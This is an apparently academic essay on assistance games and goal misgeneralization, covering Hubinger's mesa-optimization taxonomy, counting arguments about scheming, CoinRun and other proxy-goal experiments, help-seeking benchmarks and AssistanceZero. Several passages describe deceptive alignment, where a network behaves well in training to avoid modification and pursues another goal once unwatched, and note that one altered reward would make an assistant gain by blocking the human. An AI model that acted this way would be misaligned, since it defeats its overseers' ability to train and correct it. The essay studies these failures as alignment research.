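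The booking program raises the same problem, with hesitant tone in place of the black dot. Reductionism removes the worry that a program might behave perfectly everywhere and still have a hidden wrong goal. But an ordinary customer may speak firmly and forget to name the country, and whether the program then asks or books is a difference in behavior. Belrose and Pope themselves list as an open question which learned patterns of behavior prevail in unfamiliar situations. Shah's premise still works in their terms if one replaces "reasons like the ideal assistant" with "defers when the ideal assistant would".

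Their other example shows that having the right quantity inside a network may not be enough. A hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate possible operation plans, estimates the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system's behavior depends as much on which plans the language model proposes as on the aim of avoiding lawsuits. With enough proposals, it would choose absurd plans that happen to get mistakenly low estimates, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. An assistant could likewise compute an accurate belief about θ and use it to rank a list of possible actions, but rarely ask the user anything because asking is rarely on the list.

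### What training constrains

The fourth premise is true of the reward, which depends only on behavior, but other parts of training act on the network's internals. For example, weight decay affected which solution Raventós and colleagues' transformers learned. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of selection very coarse, though, and nobody knows how to write a penalty that specifically favors uncertainty about a human's goal.

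A developer can also train on more inputs. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that people collect their data, stop training and run a final test only in academic settings. Deployed systems keep adapting to new data. If the airline retrains its program on complaints, each confident user who landed in the wrong country supplies a distinguishing case. This works well for mistakes that someone notices and can repair, but poorly for those that nobody traces to the program or that do their damage the first time.

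The developer can search for distinguishing cases before deployment instead of waiting for complaints. According to Hubinger and colleagues, for every objective that training reaches more easily than the intended one, there must be a situation where the two disagree and the intended behavior is rewarded. If objectives with shorter descriptions are easier to reach, an intended objective that takes 20 bits to describe has more than a million shorter rivals, and each further bit doubles that number. The search is less hopeless than that number suggests because one kind of case can count against many rivals. For example, firm messages that leave out the country count against every rule that depends on tone alone, whichever words it reacts to.

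One reply to Shah is that his argument applies equally to every training objective. A network that learns from a reward for leaving a maze, or from human ratings, may also pick up a rule that only happens to match the intended one. This reply is correct but limited. Shah's argument is not a good reason to abandon assistance rewards for a fixed reward, and Shah says that attempts to solve the problem lead back to the work that other alignment researchers already do.

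But the problem is more serious for assistance games. Someone who trains a network to add numbers wants correct sums and need not care how the network gets them. The case for assistance games depends on the system deferring because it is uncertain about the goal, so a network that defers for another reason loses the advantage that motivated the game. On the other hand, θ changes from episode to episode and the network never observes it, so the network cannot score well by storing one goal in its weights. It has to get some information about the goal from the human, which a fixed reward does not require.

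### Three outcomes, and a rule that fits none of them

Hubinger and colleagues focus mainly on networks that become *optimizers*, meaning they search through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the network. Behavior alone does not make something an optimizer, since a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how much networks without a built-in planner plan in this way, though they see evidence that the necessary elements can occur.

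If an assistant is an optimizer and long training on varied tasks has made its behavior close to ideal, it must have learned about the training objective. The 2019 paper distinguishes three ways this could happen.

The network can *internalize* the objective, meaning it pursues what training rewards. In most games, this means storing a fixed goal, such as reaching the exit. In an assistance game with many values of θ, the weights can store only the general aim of earning the reward for whichever θ applies, along with a way to estimate θ. With few values, the weights can store the goals themselves, and the assistant then has trouble with unfamiliar goals, as the 64 training lists illustrated.

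The network can instead learn about the objective as a fact about the world and come to pursue whatever it turns out to be. Hubinger and colleagues call this *corrigible alignment* and say the objective "points to" the information. A booking program of this type tries to find out what the user wants and act on it. It is the closest of the three to the ideal assistant, and the assistance game seems to favor it. Hubinger and colleagues expect internalization to save time, because the system need not work out its objective on each run, and pointing to save space, because the environment supplies part of the description. When θ is hidden and changes every time, the assistant has to work it out on each run anyway, so internalization loses that advantage. The pointer may still be slightly off. If simulated users always give high ratings to the flights they want, a program that pursues "what this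 user will rate highly" earns the same reward as one that pursues "what this user wants."

In the third outcome, *deceptive alignment*, the network has some other goal and serves the training objective only to avoid modification. The paper illustrates this with a robot that wants to reach corner B of a small grid while training rewards corner A. The robot will run five times, and its weights can change only after the first and second runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its goal and it never reaches B again. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. Deceptive alignment requires that the network have a goal extending beyond the next change to its weights, have some model of what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end. A small network that makes one booking per episode has little reason to develop a goal that spans episodes.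 According to the paper, such goals are most plausible where good performance requires planning across episodes, but it describes its analysis of which outcome is likely as speculative.

A deceptive assistant would need an accurate belief about θ to earn the reward. It would ask a firm user which San José she meant, for the same reason that the robot goes to A. Neither good answers to the test messages nor a well-calibrated belief found inside the network would expose it.

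Cue-driven deference belongs to none of these outcomes. A network that asks whenever it detects hesitation need not search for anything, represent the user's goal or have any stake in its own future. Hubinger and colleagues allow for learned algorithms of this sort, which they compare to plants that carry out routines selected by evolution. The four possibilities differ most clearly in how the program treats a firm message that names no country:

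| Program | During a test | When it expects no further training |
|---|---|---|
| Has internalized the aim of serving whichever θ applies | Asks | Asks |
| Aims at whatever the user turns out to want | Asks | Asks |
| Complies for the sake of another goal | Asks | Does what suits its own goal |
| Asks only when the tone is hesitant | Books | Books |

The cue rule is in one respect the easiest failure to deal with, because a single well-chosen message exposes it and more training on such messages penalizes it. It also requires a much less capable network than deception does, so it can appear in far simpler systems. The types can also mix, since a program might plan a complicated journey by search and still rely on tone to decide whether to check.

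### From many programs to a likely one

The fifth premise is hard to dispute, since many programs do fit the training data. The disagreement is over whether we can infer from their number what training will probably produce. In his report *Scheming AIs*, which Belrose and Pope quote at length, Joe Carlsmith discusses an argument that we can. A *scheming* system is one that behaves well in training in order to pursue ulterior goals later. According to this argument, it can have almost any long-term goal, since almost any such goal gives it a reason to comply for now, whereas a system that values good behavior for its own sake needs a fairly specific goal. There are therefore more ways to be a schemer, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce one. One could argue similarly that an assistant will learn a rule that doesn't track the correct belief, since only one rule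 does and countless others match it in training.

Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Almost every function that fits those examples gives nonsense for the rest. If counting functions were a reliable guide, the network should almost certainly have memorized the examples and failed on new sums, but it generalized. Networks that fail in this way do exist. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced some by rewarding errors on data outside the training set. These networks were perfect or nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones, and many lay close to the networks that ordinary training finds. Gradient descent evidently does not pick at random among all the functions that fit the training data.

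Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the point with Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if you choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if you choose the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the choice is made, and the same is true of a "random" network that fits the data.

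Evan Hubinger, among others, replied that the parody counts functions, meaning complete tables of inputs and outputs, when it should count the programs or weight settings that produce them. Far more programs implement a simple function than a complex one. Among programs of exactly 100 bits, a rule that needs 20 bits leaves 80 free for irrelevant filler, so 2^80 programs implement it, while only 2^40 implement a memorized table that needs 60 bits. The rule is about a trillion times as common as the table, so by this count, networks should generalize. In the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes concludes that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin".

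That repairs the counting argument, but it also changes what the argument implies for an assistant. The outcome now depends mostly on how many more bits the belief-tracking rule needs than the shortest proxy, rather than on the number of rival rules. If "ask when the message contains a hedge" needs 30 fewer bits than "ask when the message leaves out something that matters", about a billion times as many programs implement it. But a network that can book flights already has to read requests closely, and if it can reuse that machinery, the second rule may need only a few more bits than the first. Nobody knows how many bits either rule needs. Hubinger has said that researchers do not understand the space of weight settings well enough to count in it effectively.

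The success of deep learning is also weaker evidence here than in the addition example. An assistant that asks whenever users hesitate has learned a general rule rather than memorized its training data, so it will do just as well with new users from the same source. The parody refutes the prediction that networks will memorize, but it gives little reason to think that they will learn the intended rule rather than a simple proxy that fits equally well.

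A commenter on the essay makes a better argument for optimism, based on Langosco and colleagues' coin game. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to make the agent seek it. The agent learned the intended rule even though astronomically many strange rules would still have fitted those levels. This suggests that a modest number of distinguishing cases can be enough to teach the intended goal, though two of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' three maze games required more.

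Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That estimate is about deceptive systems and has no bearing on how often training produces cue rules. One of their reasons is that networks favor functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behavior drastically in response to subtle signs that it can escape. The two booking rules do not differ in their sensitivity to small changes, since a hedge and the name of a country are each only a word or two.

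*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes a middle position: counts provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how people actually train these systems. That is enough for Shah's argument, which requires only that some of the programs that training could produce defer for the wrong reasons. The opposite habits of Lange and Sprekeler's networks show on a small scale that the same reward can lead to more than one kind of program.

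## Experiments on proxy goals and on asking for help

Most experiments on goal misgeneralization use agents that play simple video games, where a researcher can separate the intended goal from a proxy by moving an object. None of these agents served a human with a hidden goal, but some relied on a better-informed partner or could ask one for help, and they failed in ways that an assistant might too.

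### The coin and the wall

Langosco and colleagues' best-known result comes from CoinRun, a game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. The researchers trained agents with PPO on 100,000 generated levels that always had the coin beside the wall at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the enemies but generally ran past the coin.

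An agent that runs through a level will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers also calculated how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Their agents hit the coin more often than that, which suggests the coin had some influence on them. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, the agent scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible.

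A little variety in training made a large difference in the coin game. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it, and larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of the level later found them anywhere. A maze game required more variety. The mouse, which had always found its cheese in the top right corner, kept heading there until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large region during training.

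The 2% figure may be too optimistic for assistants. An agent that ignores the coin can lose the whole reward for a level, so it loses up to 2% of its reward when 2% of levels are randomized. With the same share of distinguishing cases in the booking game, the cue rule loses only about 1% (0.01 out of 0.95). CoinRun also has the same goal in every level, so the experiment shows only that training can store the wrong goal. The equivalent failure in an assistance game would be learning a wrong method of finding out the goal, which CoinRun does not test.

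Different parts of one network can also learn different proxies. PPO trains an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow. Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from CoinRun and found that its estimates were high near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was in view. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Similarly, an assistant with a separate output for predicting the user's goal could predict that goal well but still choose when to ask based on tone.

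### Which feature becomes the goal

Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find a yellow diagonal line, then had it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow color more than shape.

Brown and Young (2026) studied this kind of choice on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring in small mazes, some with one goal object and some with two in succession. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. Shape generally mattered more than color, the opposite of the earlier result, and crosses attracted the agents most. Both experiments used networks designed for images, so the type of network alone does not determine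 which feature an agent follows.

The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young rated each object using the method that rates chess players, and fitted the ratings to three quarters of the pairs. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the agents chose the higher-rated object more often. The training reward did not require this consistency, because these agents had never had to choose between two objects.

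Training order also mattered. Agents that had first learned to find one object kept some preference for its color and shape after further training on another. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents' preference for that feature grew, and they gained much less preference for the new object's other feature than they otherwise would have. For example, an agent that had learned to find red crosses and then trained on black crosses would tend to prefer crosses more strongly but gain little preference for black.

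A booking program that learned early on to react to hesitant tone might behave similarly. Further training on messages that are both hesitant and ambiguous could strengthen its response to tone while teaching it little about ambiguity. To avoid this, the extra training would have to include messages in which tone is a misleading cue. The comparison is loose, though, since colored shapes are much simpler than messages.

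### Habits that outlast their use

Asking a question is a means to an end, and agents can learn to pursue a means for its own sake. Langosco and colleagues' keys-and-chests agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying. An assistant trained where every answer was useful might likewise keep collecting answers that no longer affect what it should do.

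Short training episodes can have the same effect. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earned +1 for each apple and −1 each time a monster caught it, and could pick up shields that destroyed monsters on contact. One agent trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes did not have this problem. For an assistant, the later steps correspond to the part of a conversation after the user has settled every important detail. If training conversations end before that point, the assistant never learns when to stop asking questions.

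The language model that responded "What's 6?" had learned to ask questions from only ten examples in its prompt, each with exactly two unknown values. It handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, and the prompt told it to give the answer when all the values were known.

### Learning to follow a partner

The experiment in which Shah and colleagues' agent follows a misleading guide is the closest of these to an assistance game, because the agent's proxy goal concerns a partner who appears to know something the agent does not. The agent came from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), by the Cultural General Intelligence Team, which wanted an agent that could watch someone perform a new task once and then do it alone.

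The task takes place in a hilly landscape with obstacles and several colored spheres. The agent must visit the spheres in a hidden cyclic order that changes between episodes. It earns +1 for entering a correct sphere and −1 for a wrong one, and the first sphere it enters always counts as correct. Five spheres have 24 possible cyclic orders. One of these and its reverse both count as correct, so a random guess has a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

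In many training episodes, an expert bot that knew the order also visited the spheres. The agent received no reward for following the bot, but doing so avoided a long search that would have reduced its reward. The bot sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, so the agent also had to remember the route. The researchers added a second training objective, predicting the bot's position, so that the network would track the bot. This helped the agent learn from the bot, but it may also have made the agent more likely to rely on the bot.

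The team checked that the agent used what the expert bot showed it, because an agent might perform better whenever a partner was nearby without learning anything from the partner's route. Every task therefore had two equally good solutions, an order and its reverse, and the expert bot demonstrated only one. The agent consistently chose the one it had seen. A similar check would work for an assistant that asks questions. Researchers could keep the situation and the question the same, change the user's answer, and see whether the assistant's action changes.

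Shah and colleagues tested the agent in landscapes with five spheres, using 100 random seeds for each kind of partner. One partner, an "anti-expert", always went to a wrong sphere next and never disappeared. The agent kept following it. An agent that enters ten spheres behind such a partner earns +1 for the first and −1 for each of the other nine, for a total of −8. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with 0 or 1.

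The agent received its past rewards as input, so it had the evidence to notice the problem. After the first penalty, it could have stopped following its anti-expert partner and tried other spheres. It could even have used the partner's mistakes to improve its odds. Just after a penalty, two of the other four spheres are correct, and ruling out the one the partner heads for leaves two correct spheres among three.

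A likely explanation is that the agent had learned in training to respond to penalties by following the bot more closely. When it entered a wrong sphere while with an expert, the mistake was usually its own, such as cutting a corner or losing sight of the bot, so following more closely was the best response. With an anti-expert, the same response to penalties would make the agent follow it even more faithfully. This explanation is an inference from the training setup, as the experiment did not test why the agent ignored its rewards.

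If the explanation is right, the agent's behavior may have been close to a best response to its training partners. None of those partners was ever deliberately wrong, so Bayes' rule gave the agent no reason to suspect one. The example therefore mixes goal misgeneralization with a wrong model of the partner. Training with a few bad partners would help to tell the two apart. Suppose that 1% of partners were anti-experts, and that an agent following a true expert got a penalty at 5% of spheres through its own mistakes. The odds that the partner is an anti-expert start at 1 to 99 and rise by a factor of 1/0.05 = 20 with each penalty in a row:

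| Penalties in a row | Probability that the partner is an anti-expert |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 99% |

An ideal agent would therefore stop following after two or three penalties. If a network trained with such partners still followed them for a whole episode, a lack of warning in training could not explain its behavior. The Cultural General Intelligence Team suggested training with a wider range of partners so that the agent would learn to choose whom to copy.

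An assistant that learns to follow a human's cues could go wrong in the same way. Suppose that in training, a simulated user's first choice of flight is always right and any later trouble comes from the program's own mistakes. A real user then picks the wrong San José, although her calendar shows a hotel in the other one. The program might assume it has misread the calendar and book the flight she picked. Besides access to the calendar, the program needs training cases in which the calendar is right and the user is wrong.

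The assistant would be worse off than the agent in one respect, because it normally does not see its reward, from which it could work out θ. It has to learn of its mistakes from what the human does next, and a human who has made a mistake may not complain until much later. But the human in an assistance game shares the assistant's reward and so has a reason to correct it, whereas the expert bot gained nothing from the agent's success and had no way to object.

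### Asking a mentor for help

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether asking for help could keep the CoinRun agent from misgeneralizing. They trained one agent in the usual way, with the coin always at the end of the level, and a second "expert" agent with the coin in random places. They ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with random coins. At every step, a rule determined whether the agent took its own action or asked the expert and took the expert's action for that step.

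The researchers compared the rules for asking for help by how often the agent reached the coin when each rule had it ask in the same share of steps. They did not set a penalty for asking.

The agent's network gives each action i a raw score z_i and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a rule that looks at scores can ask at different moments from one that looks at probabilities. Trinh and colleagues tried five rules that use these numbers and two that look for unusual observations:

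| Quantity | The agent asks when it is |
|---|---|
| Probability of the likeliest action | Low |
| Raw score of the highest-scoring action | Low |
| Probability of the action the agent has just drawn | Low |
| Raw score of the action the agent has just drawn | Low |
| Entropy of the probabilities, −Σ p_i log p_i, which is larger when they are more evenly spread | High |
| Distance of the screen image from training images | High |
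| Distance of the network's internal features from those in training | High |

The two distances came from a method called Deep SVDD, which trains another network to map familiar observations into the smallest possible sphere. An observation that lands far from the center counts as an anomaly. For all seven rules, the researchers chose the cutoffs from values they had recorded in ordinary training levels. For example, setting the cutoff at the 20th percentile of the probability of the most likely action made the agent ask for help in about 20% of steps.

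All seven rules helped the agent reach the coin more often than it did alone, even when it rarely asked for help. The five rules based on actions did about equally well. Looking for anomalies in the internal features worked better than these, but looking for them in the raw image worked only slightly better, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels.

But the researchers also tried having the agent ask for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step. Random asking did significantly better than the action-based rules and about as well as the anomaly detectors. The improvement over no help therefore came from the expert's skill, and using the rules to choose when to ask added nothing. Tests of an assistant's questions need the same comparison, against an assistant that asks equally often but at random.

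Timing explains much of the difference. Under the action-based rules, the agent seldom asked for help when it passed the coin. It asked most often at the right-hand wall, where the level should have ended, and by then it had already made its mistake. Random requests came throughout the level, so some came early enough for the expert to lead the agent to the coin.

### Why the agent could not be unsure about the coin

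To find out how much better a rule could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more rules with PPO on the test levels themselves. Such rules have no practical use, since a developer would not have the test levels in advance. One rule took the screen image as input, and the other took only the first agent's internal features. Both did much better than random asking, and even better than the expert playing alone.

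The rule given the image asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it was not. The rule given only internal features asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% without it. It asked mainly near ledges. The coin was on a ledge in many levels, so asking there often brought the expert's help at the right time.

This is a small example of cue-driven deference. Training rewarded the rule for getting help that led to the coin, and the rule learned to ask for help at ledges. If the researchers had moved the coins away from ledges, it would presumably have kept asking in the wrong places. The reward was correct, and a rule that could see the screen could have asked in a better way. The ledge rule could have done little better if, as Trinh and colleagues suspect, the agent's internal features did not include the coin.

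Missing features limit any method that relies on a network's own uncertainty. Call the screen image o and the internal features that the network computes from it φ(o). The action probabilities depend on o only through φ(o), and so does every measure of uncertainty u that uses those probabilities or features. Suppose two images, o₁ and o₂, differ only in whether they show the coin, and the network computes the same features for both. Then

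u(φ(o₁)) = u(φ(o₂)),

whatever u measures. The coin cannot make the agent more or less likely to ask. To be uncertain about whether it should collect the coin or run to the wall, the network would need to compute something that differs between the two images.

Even a network that did register the coin could be confident at the wrong moment, because the action-based rules measure uncertainty about the next action, not about the goal. An agent that moves right with probability 0.99 and does something else with probability 0.01 has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even choice between two actions. The entropy is just as low if moving right leads to the wrong goal.

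The evidence that the coin was missing from the features is indirect. The features may have contained a faint trace of the coin that was harder to use than the ledges, and Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin less often than they would have if it had been invisible. Training a probe to detect the coin from the features would be a more direct test. In practice, though, a trace that PPO could not use even with access to the test levels would not help much.

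Instead of relying on one network's confidence, Shah and colleagues discuss training several networks, or a distribution over networks, and having the system defer to a human wherever they disagree. They warn that requiring all the networks to agree may make the system too cautious, while averaging their outputs makes it depend on the developer's assumptions about which networks are likely. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues got the same behavior from several random starting points, so a group of ordinary agents would probably all run past the coin, with no disagreement to make the system defer.

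An assistance reward should make some features harder to ignore. The CoinRun agent could ignore the coin because the wall marked the same spot. A booking program with some users traveling to each San José has to distinguish the two cities to earn its reward. But an agent trained on an assistance reward can still ignore whatever stays constant in training. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, an assistant that had learned the intended goal would ask whether she wanted to meet in person or online. One that had learned to book restaurants would not ask, and would try to talk her out of a video call.

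### Asking for help in nineteen environments

CoinRun might be an unusually bad case, so several of the same researchers built a larger set of tests, called YRC-Bench after the problem of "learning to yield and request control". The first version, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), compared 23 methods in 19 environments: three simple grid worlds, eleven video games and five tasks for a robot arm. The final version, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), was published in a journal.

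In each environment, a "novice" agent masters the training tasks alone and then faces harder or unfamiliar ones, with an expert available. At every step, a coordination policy decides which of them acts, including when to return control to the novice. Each step by the expert subtracts a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step, and the researchers scored each method over a range of α values. At α = 1, a policy that always uses the expert earns a net reward of about zero.

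The policy must be ready before it has access to the expert or the new tasks. To choose between candidates, Danesh and colleagues simulated these conditions by training a deliberately weak novice on a small number of tasks and using the real novice as its expert. They kept the candidate that did best in this simulation. This worked fairly well, and choosing candidates under the true test conditions instead made little difference in most environments.

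No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking for help at random, with a well-chosen probability, again beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. Rules based on action probabilities or scores did better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments, whereas Deep SVDD did better in CoinRun. These results leave developers little basis for choosing a rule in advance.

When Danesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a coordination policy with access to the expert and the test tasks, it did substantially better than the other methods in 10 of the 19 environments. So reinforcement learning can teach an agent when to ask for help under the right training conditions, and a single cutoff on a confidence score is often too simple. In 15 environments, the trained policies did better when they saw the raw observations as well as the novice's internal features or action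 probabilities. The researchers conclude that an agent trained only to work alone does not develop useful, easily readable information about its own uncertainty.

An assistant trained on an assistance reward works with a user, so it has a reason to develop such information. It also needs help learning what the user wants, which is different from the help available in CoinRun and YRC-Bench. The experts there knew how to do a task that the agent did badly, and a skilled enough agent would never have needed them. But a booking program that never makes a technical mistake still has to find out which San José the user means.

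## Deep reinforcement learning in assistance games

A network trained on an assistance reward can learn to seek information about a goal that only its partner knows. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) showed this in small grid worlds in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*. Their assistants' behavior came entirely from trained networks, without an exact solver or a hand-built belief, whereas a planner produced the conditional plan of the cooking robot described earlier.

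### A learned question

Two agents move around a grid of 25 cells that holds ten objects of two kinds. One agent, the "principal", stands in for a human and sees which kind to collect, but the other, the assistant, does not. Whenever either agent steps onto an object, both earn +1 if it is the right kind and −1 if it is not. An episode lasts ten steps. Each agent has a recurrent network that estimates how much reward will follow each action, and the two networks learn together. After training, a person can take the principal's place.

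On tasks not seen in training, the pair earned 4.6 on average, compared with 4.0 for a principal trained to work alone and 4.9 for a pair whose assistant could also see the target. Woodward and colleagues then subtracted 0.4 from the reward each time the principal moved. The assistant did nearly all the collecting, earning 3.2 of the pair's 3.6, and could infer the target even from the principal staying still. When the researchers removed the assistant's memory in the first version of the game, it kept moving but never collected an object.

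The assistant therefore used what it had seen earlier in the episode, but it did not need to remember much. With only two possible goals, one revealing move by the principal is almost enough to identify the goal. A flag with the values "first kind", "second kind" and "don't know yet" would work almost as well.

In another version, each agent could see only one cell in every direction. The assistant stayed with the principal until the principal made a revealing choice, and then went off to collect objects by itself.

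In the smallest game, which had one object and a penalty of 0.1 for each of the principal's moves, the assistant learned to ask the principal a question and the principal learned to answer it, though neither behavior was programmed. The assistant could see the target kind in half of the tasks, so the principal did not know whether the assistant needed help. When the assistant could not see the target kind, it moved into the principal's field of view. The principal then moved until it saw the object, and took one more step toward it only if the object was worth collecting.

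However, the assistant's uncertainty always coincided with a blank in its input, so a cue-driven rule, "move into view when the target is blank", would produce the same behavior as asking when uncertain. The game had only eight possible tasks, all used for both training and testing, so the network could also have memorized a response to each one. A better test would have the principal reveal the target before the assistant could ask, while leaving the input blank, in which case an assistant that tracked its uncertainty would not ask.

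Ten people later took the principal's place in a version with images of lemons and plums. They averaged 4.2 with an assistant and 3.8 without one. In 12% of games the assistant collected the wrong fruit throughout, because it misread a partner unlike the one it had trained with. In the other games, pairs of a person and an assistant did as well as pairs of networks.

### Why PPO built almost nothing

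The Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues has more than 10^400 possible goals instead of two. The players build on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each of which can hold one of ten block types, including air. The goals are houses that people built in an earlier study, some of which the researchers held out for testing. The assistant needs little knowledge of the goal to dig out a foundation that the human has outlined, but much more to help with decorations.

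With a fixed human model, an assistance game becomes a POMDP, as Rohin Shah and others showed in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). PPO with a recurrent network has done well on other POMDPs, so Laidlaw and colleagues tried it first. They tested each assistant over 1,000 episodes with a human model that imitates real builders.

| Assistant | Share of the house built by the assistant | Human model's place and break actions |
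|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 |
| PPO with memory | 0.0% | 203 |
| PPO without memory | 2.2% | 200 |
| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 3.5% | 200 |
| The same, with an extra training signal for placing blocks | 7.2% | 191 |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 |

Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this failure to noise in the reward. The shared reward depends partly on what the human does, which the assistant can barely influence, and even a sensible guess about the house is sometimes wrong. An untrained network places blocks almost at random, and most of them are mistakes that lower the reward, so the easiest thing for it to learn is to stop placing blocks. Once it has stopped, it gets almost no further evidence about which blocks would have been right.

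An assistant that builds nothing leaves every decision to the human, even when the rest of the house is obvious. Its waiting does not depend on any belief about the goal, though it can look like deference. Lange and Sprekeler's networks that never pulled the uncertain lever had learned a similar behavior.

The two aids that raised the figure to 7.2% changed what the network was learning. One was an extra signal that compared each block the assistant placed with the block that belonged there, and it faded out over the first two million steps. The other gave the assistant reward only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous. If the human is about to place the last ten blocks, the shared reward gives the assistant 10 whoever places them, but the altered reward gives it 10 only if it places them itself, so it gains by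 preventing the human from placing them.

### How AssistanceZero works

Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that PPO failed because it had to learn two tasks at once from the same noisy reward, predicting the goal and acting on that prediction. Their method, AssistanceZero, separates the two tasks. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves.

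AlphaZero's search needs to know what state and what reward each move leads to. In an assistance game, both depend on θ, because the human's next action depends on θ too. AssistanceZero therefore uses a recurrent network with four outputs. Given the history h, they are:

- a policy π(a | h), the probability of each assistant action;
- a value V(h), an estimate of the reward still to come;
- a goal prediction p(θ | h), which gives the probability of each block type at each location;
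- a prediction of the human's next action, p(a^H | h).

Before each action in training, the program runs 100 simulations. Each one goes through the following steps:

1. It chooses the assistant action with the highest value of Q(h, a) + π(a | h) × √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Q is the action's average result in earlier simulations, N(h, a) is how often the search has tried it, and N(h) is the total for all actions. The second term favors actions that the policy considers promising but that the search has seldom tried.
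2. It draws a human action from the network's predictions.
3. It works out the new state, adds both actions to the history, and runs the network again to get a new goal prediction.
4. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted goals. If stone belongs at a location with probability 0.7 and the location should otherwise stay empty, placing stone there scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
5. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history that the search has not visited, uses V to estimate the rest, and passes the result back to the actions that led there.

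The assistant then favors the actions that the search tried most often. Because the goal prediction changes after each simulated human action, the search can in principle find that it is worth waiting to see what the human does. Fern and colleagues' simplest method did not account for the value of waiting.

After collecting a batch of play, the program adjusts the network to reduce the average over all steps of

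KL(π_search ‖ π) + 0.01 × (V − G)² − 3 log p(θ | h) + λ KL(p ‖ p_old) − log p(a^H | h).

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term trains the policy to imitate the search, and the second trains V to match G, the discounted reward that actually followed. The third and fifth terms train the network to give high probability to the true house and to the human's actual action. The fourth term, whose weight λ rises from 0 to 30 during training, penalizes goal predictions that are far from p_old, the prediction the network made when it collected the data.

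With AssistanceZero, the human model and the assistant together completed 80% of the house, up from 71% for the human model alone, and the human model needed 42 fewer actions. The comparison with PPO is not perfectly even because, by the paper's settings, AssistanceZero trained for about 8.2 million steps and PPO for about 4.9 million. But PPO's assistants had converged on building very little, and there is no sign that more of the same training would have improved them.

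### The simulated humans and the human study

To choose a human model, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 episodes. In half the episodes the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player assisted. The researchers compared eight human models. Two learned by reinforcement learning to build as efficiently as possible. Three learned to imitate people from the solo episodes, the assisted episodes or both. The other three used a method called piKL, which combines an imitation model with search to choose actions that make progress on the house and look human.

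| Human model | Error in predicting people who build alone (cross-entropy) | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation, solo data | 2.11 | 30% |
| Imitation, assisted data | 2.13 | 40% |
| Imitation, all data | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL, solo data | 2.18 | 66% |
| piKL, assisted data | 2.25 | 74% |
| piKL, all data | 1.98 | 75% |
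| Real people | – | 80% |

The two efficient builders built much faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. The imitators were best at predicting a person's next action, but small errors accumulated and slowed their building. The piKL models came closest to people overall.

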